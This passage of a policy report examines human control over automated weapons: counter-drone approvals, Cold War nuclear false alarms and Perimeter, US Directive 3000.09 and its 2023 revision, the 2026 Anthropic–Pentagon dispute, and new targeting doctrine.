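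The two laser incidents are some evidence that acting too quickly is a real risk, but they don't show how often troops hit the wrong target. They became public because the FAA closed the airspace, while successful shots may have stayed secret. A list of everything US forces have fired at or jammed, including what each target turned out to be, would be much better evidence.

The Pentagon's new records could help to answer the other half of the question, because they should show how long each approval took and whether a drone spied on or attacked a base while its commander was waiting. If that happened often, and reviewers rarely found a serious fault, the case for shorter reviews would be strong. If reviews regularly led to changes such as a no-fire sector near a runway, cutting them would remove an effective protection. The records should also cover the faults that reviewers caught and the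 accidents that followed quick approvals, because recording only the harm done by delays would be misleading.

Comparable test results would also help. In March, Task Force 401 adopted standard guidelines for testing counter-drone systems, and it later agreed to exchange test data with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), according to ExecutiveGov's *NNSA, JIATF-401 Expand Counter-UAS Collaboration*. The NNSA has ordered counter-drone systems from Anduril for four of its sites under a $140 million contract. Sharing data could save both organisations from repeating tests. This is the most convincing way to save time because it does not require anyone to accept more risk.

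Some checks take so little time that agencies should adopt them without waiting for this evidence. Before firing, an operator can ask the other agencies in the area whether they are flying a drone, and a second person can look at the camera image. These steps might have saved the drone at Fort Hancock and the balloons at El Paso. A slow-moving target usually leaves time for both checks, but they become harder if a dozen drones arrive at once, so agencies need to share their flight plans before an attack.

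## Nuclear launch: false warnings and the rule of human decision

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, warning sensors, computers and communication links that a government uses to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and to order the launch. No nuclear-armed state is known to leave that decision to a computer, although accounts of a Soviet system called Perimeter differ on how close it came. But computers have been used to warn of attacks for decades, and between 1979 and 1983 they repeatedly gave false warnings of missile attacks.

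### From sensor to launch

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described the American warning chain for the Senate. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then detect the missile itself. The two methods rely on different physical effects, so something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other.

Computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in a Colorado mountain, combined the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, its backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four command posts.

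All of this was automatic, but people made the assessment, which had three stages. Duty officers at the four posts first held a missile display conference by telephone. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

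The first stage, the missile display conference, was routine. Officers held 3,850 from January 1979 to June 1980, or about seven a day. Only 147 concerned a possible threat to North America, and the officers called four threat assessment conferences.

Only the president can order a US nuclear launch. The president proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon then sends the missile crews an encoded order. The crews compare it with codes locked in their safe, and officers must turn their keys together. Electronics carry the order, but a person has to act at each step. Once the keys have turned, the launch sequence runs automatically and nobody can recall the missile.

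A missile from a Soviet silo would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. If the president wanted to launch before it landed, the time available was:

time for the president = warning time − time to assess the warning − time to send and carry out the order

With 25 minutes of warning, 6 minutes for assessment and an assumed 5 minutes for transmitting the order, the president would have 14 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might give only 7 minutes of warning, less than the 11 minutes needed for assessment and transmission.

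The pressure to decide quickly comes from the plan to launch early. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the US Air Force wanted missiles it could launch within minutes, and the Minuteman was such a missile. A government that waits for the first explosions has more time to find out whether a warning is false, but if the attack is real, it may lose many of its missiles and perhaps its leaders.

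### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live system

On 9 November 1979 the displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The press reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the data came from software that simulated an attack for a test of NORAD's computers and somehow got into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

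The simulated attack was convincing because it was designed to be. In a report included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD staff could not immediately tell it was false. The officers compared the display with the sensors, which were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. SAC and the Pentagon received some of this data directly, so their officers noticed the contradiction within a minute. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes.

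In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown wrote that they did not, and that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown was closer to the events, though he had reason to reassure the president. Another document collection from the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes.

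Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that in November 1979 an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The date is in doubt, and the hour fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 better.

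NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but officials refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm, it got a $16 million test facility away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

The Soviet Union had already made a similar mistake in January 1978, when the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran its live computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer sent a report of a missile attack from China to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and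 nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of those zeros with twos.

On 28 May 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. A much longer alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter.

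| Time since the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC sends crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| Soon afterwards | A missile display conference begins, and 220 missiles appear as having already landed |
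| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

The officers had good reasons to disbelieve the numbers. As in 1979, the sensors showed nothing. The displays at different posts also disagreed, and the numbers changed in a way that did not fit a real attack. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

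NORAD's staff could not explain the alarm, because their own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false figures. They had no way to see what their computers were sending to the other posts.

Formally closing the incident took 32 minutes, longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have needed to arrive. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but calling such a conference automatically set off further precautions. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

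NORAD then ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and another false warning appeared on 6 June. A software fix installed after the first alarm failed to catch the error. Department of Defense records show that NORAD rejected the data at once, but SAC had again ordered its crews to start their engines and did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display that day.

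The chip probably did not explain everything. Some displays showed 9,000 missiles and 6 missiles, figures that a fault inserting only twos could not produce. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

SAC's bomber crews moved only on a human order, but the duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of an attack, so his approval added almost no judgement. After June, his instructions required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. NORAD also gave its staff a display of outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format to test the lines. Brzezinski (1980) wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a telephone link between the centres, kept open at all times, would let officers override a false warning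 faster.

### How close the American alarms came

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to launching a nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the false information. Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, and people would have had to make many more decisions before an attack. But GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible if "reactions" means sending up bombers or moving forces, which could have alarmed Soviet officers watching for signs of an attack.

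The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, objects that the outcome depended partly on timing. Officers might have been more willing to believe the display during a serious crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment. On 15 March 1980, 11 weeks before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading towards the United States. If the chip had failed that day, officers checking the sensors would have found real missiles, though far fewer than the screen showed.

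Brown accepted that false alerts would happen again. According to the Department of Defense, he told Carter that human safeguards would catch them and that there was no chance of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data. "No chance" is too strong, because catching a handful of false alerts does not rule out a rare failure. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had complained after the 1979 alarm of "complacency" about handling such alerts. GAO found that by 1985 NORAD had fixed some of the faults, but false reports had not stopped.

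### September 1983: the Soviet satellites

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites. A computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The second report raised the warning level to "missile attack", and the system automatically passed the warning to higher command posts.

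Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also saw no launch in the satellite's picture, which they could view separately from the computer's conclusion. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but the officers had to report sooner. The Soviet Union had no forward-based radars like the American ones, so its radars would have detected incoming missiles late. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

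Podvig, drawing on Petrov's account, gives three other reasons for his decision. An attack without warning seemed unlikely, a real one would have involved far more missiles, and the satellite system was so new that nobody fully trusted it. The Soviet Union had formally accepted it for service only nine months earlier. Petrov's distrust protected him from the automation bias that affected the Patriot crews of 2003, but it depended on the system's poor record, and an officer with a more reliable system would have had less reason to question it.

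Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this overstates the danger, because the Soviet procedure did not require a response to a warning alone. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leaders issued a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for one. The leaders would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before deciding whether to launch. Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, the most serious likely result would have been the preliminary command. Podvig also finds no sign that the General Staff was preparing to act, and notes that alarms reached it fairly often.

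His argument about the procedure is persuasive, but Soviet records are incomplete, and frightened leaders might not have followed the procedure. The National Security Archive (2018) has published documents showing that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike in 1983. The preliminary command itself also mattered, because it removed a barrier to launch and allowed a backup command post to act if the leaders died.

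Soviet officers also seem to have been willing to disregard orders that made no sense. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about 30 command centres of the missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one of the centres recognised the mistake and did not obey.

### Perimeter

The Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions before retaliating, but the first explosions might kill them. Perimeter was meant to ensure that somebody could still order a response. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet missile forces; Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command; and the journalist David Hoffman, who described it in his book *The Dead Hand*.

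In their accounts, the leaders activate the system in a crisis rather than keeping it always ready to fire. Podvig, who relies heavily on Yarynich, says a reserve command post gets its authority from the preliminary command. Sensors then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* lists the signals as ground shaking, flashes of light and air pressure, and says three officers are in the bunker, but it is less well sourced than the other accounts.

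The reserve post must also establish that it has lost contact with the leaders and the General Staff. If all these conditions hold, the duty crew in a protected bunker can launch command rockets. These carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders in flight to missiles in their silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

The Soviet Union seems to have tested this last step on 13 November 1984. According to *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009), a missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about 40 minutes later a heavy intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites recorded both launches, but nobody saw much significance in them. The system entered service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which summarises a magazine article based on an interview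 with Yarynich.

The most important dispute is over whether the crew could refuse to launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, discussing the same magazine article, describes a man in a bunker with a launch button, which would keep a human in the loop and make the system less automatic than the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. In the version known as the Dead Hand, the post would issue the order automatically once the conditions were met. Podvig says that Soviet officials discussed this mode in the 1980s but that it lacked support among the leaders and never operated. He also says that how much autonomy the crew actually has is unknown. A crew with orders to launch whenever three lights came on would have little more say than SAC's duty officer had in June 1980.

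It is also unclear whether Russia still uses the system, and in what form. Yarynich described it as still active, while the National Security Archive wrote in 2012 that the system may have operated into the early 1990s and that only Russian documents could settle the matter.

### Did Perimeter make war less likely?

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. Suppose a Soviet leader receives a warning like the one in 1983, and it might be real. If he believes his death would prevent any retaliation, he has a strong reason to launch at once. With Perimeter as a backup, he can activate it and wait. If the warning is false, no explosions follow and no missiles are launched.

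Podvig's evidence supports the general idea that leaders have less need to launch early if they can accept losing most of their weapons. Soviet planners aimed for guaranteed retaliation against a fairly small number of targets and expected to lose most of their land-based weapons first. In one document, they assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

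A system that guarantees retaliation can discourage an enemy from trying to kill the leadership, but only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union lost this benefit by keeping Perimeter secret. Soviet officials considered telling the United States whenever they activated the automatic mode, but never did. American planners of the 1980s might therefore have thought that a strike on Moscow would prevent a response. Secrecy weakened the case for Perimeter without destroying it, because the system could calm Soviet leaders whether or not the Americans knew about it.

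The risk of error is a more serious objection. The conditions for launch are meant to confirm one another, but a single event could produce several of them. For example, one accidental nuclear explosion near a communications centre would set off the blast sensors and cut the links to Moscow. Requiring explosions in several places would reduce this risk. The duty crew would still have to decide whether to launch without being able to consult anyone, and with less information than Petrov had. Hoffman reports that Blair was uneasy about leaving launch orders to a few people in such a highly automated system.

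The United States chose to rely more on rapid launch. Blair thought that plans from the late 1970s for launching under attack had weakened earlier safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that a Soviet attack was under way. Wright argues that the United States should give up the option of launching under attack. In 2015 it had about 1,500 warheads on land-based and submarine missiles. Losing all 450 land-based missiles would have left about 1,050 warheads on submarines, which he thought enough to deter any attack. Supporters of the option reply that a president should have every choice available, and that if missiles were taken off alert, both sides might race to put them back on in a crisis. Wright answers that there would be no such race if the war plans no longer included early launch. His case is strong as long as submarines remain hard to find.

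### Who has promised human control

Several governments adopting AI have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This was a Biden administration policy, and a later president can replace it.

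Congress stated in the defence act for the 2025 financial year that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The statement guides officials but does not forbid any system or withhold money from one. A bill introduced in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, would have barred federal spending on a launch system without meaningful human control, but it did not become law in that Congress.

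Britain's 2022 strategy for AI in defence promised human political control of the country's nuclear weapons at all times. Britain, France and the United States made a joint promise the same year, in a statement for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. These are political commitments that a court could not enforce.

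On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was valuable because China had not previously made one like it jointly with the United States. But it appeared in the two governments' accounts of a meeting, not in a treaty, and it did not define human control or provide for inspections. It also covered less than the American, British and French promises, because it mentioned only the decision and not the information behind it.

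In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It called on nuclear-armed states to affirm in their published policies that such systems would remain under human control. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it.

Russia's published doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Since 2020 it has also listed "reliable data" on a missile launch against Russia or its allies among the possible grounds for using them. Podvig notes that this allows a launch based only on early warning, though the provision may be meant to keep an attacker guessing and is not necessarily Russia's preferred plan. A president who followed this doctrine and made every decision personally could still launch because of a software error.

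### Bad information at the first step

A president who has 14 minutes to respond cannot inspect a satellite's raw data. By the time a warning reaches the president, computers have filtered it and officers have summarised it. If every officer has relied on the same wrong display, their agreement gives the president no extra protection against a false warning. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 also relied on a wrong display.

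A human at the last step can still help, especially by asking whether an attack makes political sense, as Petrov did. This check is least reliable in a severe crisis, when an attack would make political sense.

AI could improve the early steps, for example by recognising sunlight on clouds that older software mistook for a missile. It could also produce mistakes that are harder to spot. The chip's errors in 1980 looked absurd because different posts showed different numbers of missiles, and missiles were reported to have landed when there had been no explosion. A program that combined data from all the sensors into one consistent picture might hide such contradictions. If officers then asked NORAD staff why the program had reported an attack, the staff might not know.

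In 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers rejected false warnings after comparing the computer's conclusion with sensor data that reached them separately or in another form. The promises to keep humans involved in "informing" a decision come closest to protecting that check, but having a person read a single AI summary could satisfy them. None of the commitments requires a separate display of the sensor data.

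## US Directive 3000.09 and its revision

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can select or attack targets with some independence. It covers the automatic modes of Patriot and Phalanx, remote guns on military bases, and missiles and drones that home in on a target. The department issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. Because it is an internal order, the department can change it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the 2023 text appears to still be in force.

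### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let an operator halt an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

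A semi-autonomous weapon may automate nearly everything except the choice of target. Its software can find and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, choose the moment to fire and guide the missile. A gun that follows a person and times its own shot is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator picked that person.

A "specific target group" means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a type of tank or aircraft. An operator who sends a drone after four tanks seen crossing a bridge has selected a group. If the operator sends the same drone to search a valley for any tank of that model, the drone selects the target and counts as autonomous.

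The directive counts missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only the selected targets. Suppose a crew fires at a warship 40 kilometres away and the missile flies at 240 metres a second. During the flight of nearly three minutes, a ship moving at 15 metres a second can travel 2.5 kilometres, so the seeker may have to search a circle of about 20 square kilometres. On an empty sea, that circle contains only the warship, but in a busy strait the missile might lock on to a ferry. The missile's category therefore depends partly on the crew's knowledge of the surrounding traffic, so an inspector could not determine the category by examining the hardware.

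### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central rule requires a weapon's design to let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the weapon, area, period and kind of target, and then let the weapon fire without approving each shot.

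American diplomats have defended the wording as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons and situations. That is a good reason not to require approval for every shot at incoming rockets. But the directive sets no minimum level of human involvement, so it is hard to show that anyone has violated it. Suppose one commander lets a drone hunt for tanks over one square kilometre for ten minutes, and another lets it hunt over 100 square kilometres for a day. The second drone has 100 times the area and 144 times as long in which to encounter something its commander did not foresee. Both commanders made a judgment before launch, and the directive has no numerical limit that separates an acceptable mission from an unacceptable one.

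Other requirements make the standard somewhat more specific. Operators must be able to see the system's status and must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment and follow the law of war. These rules would have addressed some of the problems of the Patriot crews in 2003, who had little training in how the software could be wrong.

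### Testing

Every weapon under the directive must be tested, including semi-autonomous ones. Engineers verify that the hardware and software match their specification and validate that the system does the job its users need. Testers then try the system under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and look for unintended behaviour. They also attack its computers. For a weapon with AI, they must check that the AI is robust and that programmers can quickly retrain or correct it with new data.

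Testing continues after the first operational trials. When programmers change the software, testers must confirm that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature. A new operating state, such as an added automatic mode, needs its own tests. A change in how the system moves between states may require testing the whole system again.

The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It leaves the minimum thresholds to the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. As with the counter-drone laser, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If programmers change the software every month and testers start again each time, the testers need about 36,000 trials a year. Most of these would have to be simulations, which the directive encourages, but a simulation only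 covers situations that its programmers included.

### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding. The first review requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. The second also requires three approvals, but the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

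At the development stage, the officials verify that commanders will be able to exercise judgment, that the weapon is designed to operate only within the intended time and area, and that its design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

At the fielding stage, they check that tests have shown how the weapon performs under realistic conditions and how quickly programmers can correct unwanted behaviour. Training must also be available, monitoring must be in place to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings and data, and lawyers must have finished their review.

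A weapon must go through both stages of review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside what the officials approved. For example, a weapon approved for use against armoured vehicles in open desert might need a new review before it is used against them in a city.

The definitions leave room for experiments. For most projects, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, and fielding means operational use, not tests or exercises. The Army would therefore not need senior review to test a robot dog that chose its own targets on a firing range. Sending the same prototype on an operational patrol would count as fielding.

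In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the two stages can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit on a waiver. A waiver removes the senior review and its checklists, but not the separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment. Waivers make sense for a weapon that could save a base under attack next week, but they also let the deputy secretary alone bypass a review that otherwise requires the joint approval of three officials.

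### The exemptions

Four uses do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which their designers intend them to work as autonomous weapons.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets to stop attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. They must be for the local defence of installations with personnel, or of vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard.
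- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend deployed vehicles or vessels that are remotely piloted or autonomous.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

The base-defence exemption applies only when several conditions are all met. An operator must be able to halt an engagement. The base must have people on it, though the weapon may be elsewhere and connected to the base through a network. The attack must be either time-critical, as when a rocket will land within seconds, or a saturation attack, in which many weapons arrive at once. The directive does not define either term. A single slow drone that gives the crew 90 seconds to decide does not seem to fit either term well, but an officer could argue that even 90 seconds is critical.

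Materiel means equipment, so this exemption does not cover weapons that select people as targets. But in ordinary military usage, materiel includes crewed equipment, such as a fighter aircraft with a pilot inside. Automatic fire at crewed aircraft could therefore be exempt, even though the problem with Patriot in 2003 was misidentified aircraft.

Exempt weapons still need tests, legal review and trained operators, but not the specific check by senior officials on risks to non-targets. Their developers must record why the exemption applies before formal development and again before fielding. The case for the exemption is that missiles and rockets leave crews too little time to react, and that the military has used such defences for decades. But long use can make officials think a design is safe when the circumstances that would expose its faults have not yet occurred.

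### Three machines and the review

The directive does not cover an unarmed patrol robot, even one that drives itself. It would not have covered the MDARS robots in Nevada even if they had been armed, because the Department of Energy ran them and the directive binds only the Department of Defense. If a military base armed its robot with pepper spray, the directive would apply, because it covers non-lethal force. The robot would not need senior review if an operator chose each person to spray, but it would need both stages of that review if it chose people by itself.

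A land-based Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, because it selects rockets and fires at them without approval. Its crew can hold fire, which makes it operator-supervised. On an occupied base under rocket attack, it qualifies for the exemption from senior review. It would lose the exemption if it guarded an empty depot or if the crew had no way to stop it.

The crew's ability to halt the gun matters mainly before it fires. If an operator sees a helicopter after a burst has begun and takes two seconds to react, the gun will already have fired about 150 rounds. The directive classifies a weapon by whether its design lets operators intervene in time, but whether they can depends on what a particular crew can see and how fast they can act.

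A sentry gun that fires on people by itself needs senior review even if an operator watches it and can stop it, because the exemption for supervised weapons covers only materiel targets. The directive does not ban such a gun, but its developers would have to convince senior officials that it could tell a fighter from a civilian or someone surrendering. That would be very hard with sensors that recognise people mainly by heat and movement. Confining the gun to a fenced strip would limit the danger, but not for a lost worker or a refugee inside the strip.

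Small changes in a machine or its use can change the result:

| Machine | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed patrol robot | Outside the directive | No |
| Patrol robot that jams drones by itself | Autonomous | No |
| Patrol robot that sprays people by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
| Phalanx defending an occupied base, with a crew able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
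| The same gun with no crew able to stop it | Autonomous | Yes |
| Sentry gun that fires only at a person the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same gun with an extra mode for firing on people by itself | Autonomous | Yes |

The last row would apply to a gun such as South Korea's Super aEgis II if the US military bought it. The military could not avoid the review just by promising to use only the mode that requires human approval.

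### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gives routine reasons for the new version: the department and the world had changed over the decade, and the department's rules require it to reissue directives periodically. The structure stayed much the same, but a comparison with the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) shows changes in both directions.

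Several changes made the policy stricter. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its engagements within the time its commander intended, and the revised version requires it to do so within the intended geographic area as well. The revision also added the check on risks to non-targets, the requirement that programmers be able to correct a weapon quickly, and the department's ethical principles for AI. A working group of policy, legal, technical and testing staff now helps the senior officials with each review.

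Other changes loosened the directive. The old base-defence exemption covered only "manned installations" and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. The new one allows the weapon to be in a different place from what it defends, and a separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Defending uncrewed systems is a significant addition because saving lives was the strongest reason for letting a machine fire without approval, whereas a weapon that defends an empty drone boat may put people at risk to protect equipment.

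The old version barred supervised base defences from selecting humans as targets, while the new one limits them to materiel targets. The result is the same for the sentry gun, but the concern about people was explicit in the old version, and readers of the new one have to know that "materiel" excludes people.

The 2012 text also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves when communications were lost. The 2023 text has no such rule. A weapon designed to do this would still count as autonomous and would usually need senior review, but designers no longer have an explicit instruction to consider what happens when the link fails, which is when a drone is most likely to be unsupervised.

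The revision also dropped an exception to the waiver, which in 2012 could not remove the legal review. Lawyers must still review each weapon under another paragraph of the directive and under other Pentagon rules, so the change seems to affect when senior officials see the legal review, not whether one takes place.

Human Rights Watch has criticised both versions. Its main objections are that the "appropriate" standard falls short of meaningful human control, that officials can waive the review, and that the policy does not bind other agencies, such as the CIA. The last two points follow from the directive's text. The last also matters for cases in earlier sections, since Energy Department guards operate remote guns at nuclear sites and Customs and Border Protection staff fired the laser near El Paso.

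Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that received requests for senior review, defended the update. He told Breaking Defense that it did not change the approval requirements, and that the working group collects the information senior leaders need to make good decisions. Senior officials did keep the final decision, but the new exemption reduced the number of weapons they have to review. The Department of Defense also pointed out that all its weapons need extensive testing and oversight, and that senior review is an additional step.

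Critics and defenders of the directive are partly addressing different questions. Human Rights Watch asks whether a machine may ever decide to kill a person, which the directive allows if the right officials agree, while the Pentagon addresses whether such a weapon would be carefully reviewed first. Under the written procedure it probably would be, but outsiders cannot easily judge how careful the reviews are in practice because the Pentagon does not routinely publish them. The defence act for the 2025 financial year requires annual reports to Congress's defence committees until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

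### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the question of who sets limits on military AI became part of a contract dispute. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

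Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued.

The company was asking for a stricter limit than the directive sets. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous weapon", but it lets Pentagon officials approve a sentry gun that selects and shoots people without an operator, which would fit any ordinary meaning of the phrase. A contract that ruled out such weapons would have prevented officials from approving any that used Claude.

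The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, and no supplier should be able to overrule them. If each supplier set its own limits, commanders might also have to work out during a war which software they could use for which target. But a company may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable, and it is normal for a seller to refuse to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe. The directive gives suppliers little lasting assurance, because the department can rewrite it and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

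A court could settle whether the government treated Anthropic lawfully, but that would not decide how much human control a weapon needs.

### The April targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the military revised its targeting doctrine, which covers how US forces choose what to attack. The doctrine does not replace the directive, which governs the design, approval and use of weapons. But the doctrine's new chapter on the future goes further than a forecast of AI initiating actions while people monitor it. According to NDTV, which carried Bloomberg's report, the chapter says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

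The same doctrine warns that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal problems. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. The directive does not supply them either, because its main standard depends on the word "appropriate", which is ambiguous.

The revision also adds material on limiting civilian harm. Weeks before its approval, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The Joint Staff described the revision as the result of several years' work, and it is not clear whether the war with Iran influenced it. The public cannot check the wording because the latest public version dates from 2018.

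### "Always in the loop"

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders are in charge of every decision.

The 2023 directive defines a class of weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, exempts some of them from senior review, and has a procedure for approving others. It does not require a human in the loop. In the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot, the human is only on the loop.

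A reader would naturally take the official's statement to mean that a person approves every attack, but neither the directive nor the automatic air defences support that reading. The statement could still be accurate in a narrow sense. The critical decision might be the order to switch Phalanx to automatic mode, with each shot counting only as a result of that order. The statement about AI might also exclude older systems such as Phalanx, whose software follows fixed rules about speed and path.

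Practice can also change without any change in the directive. The department could approve an autonomous weapon tomorrow under its existing rules.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

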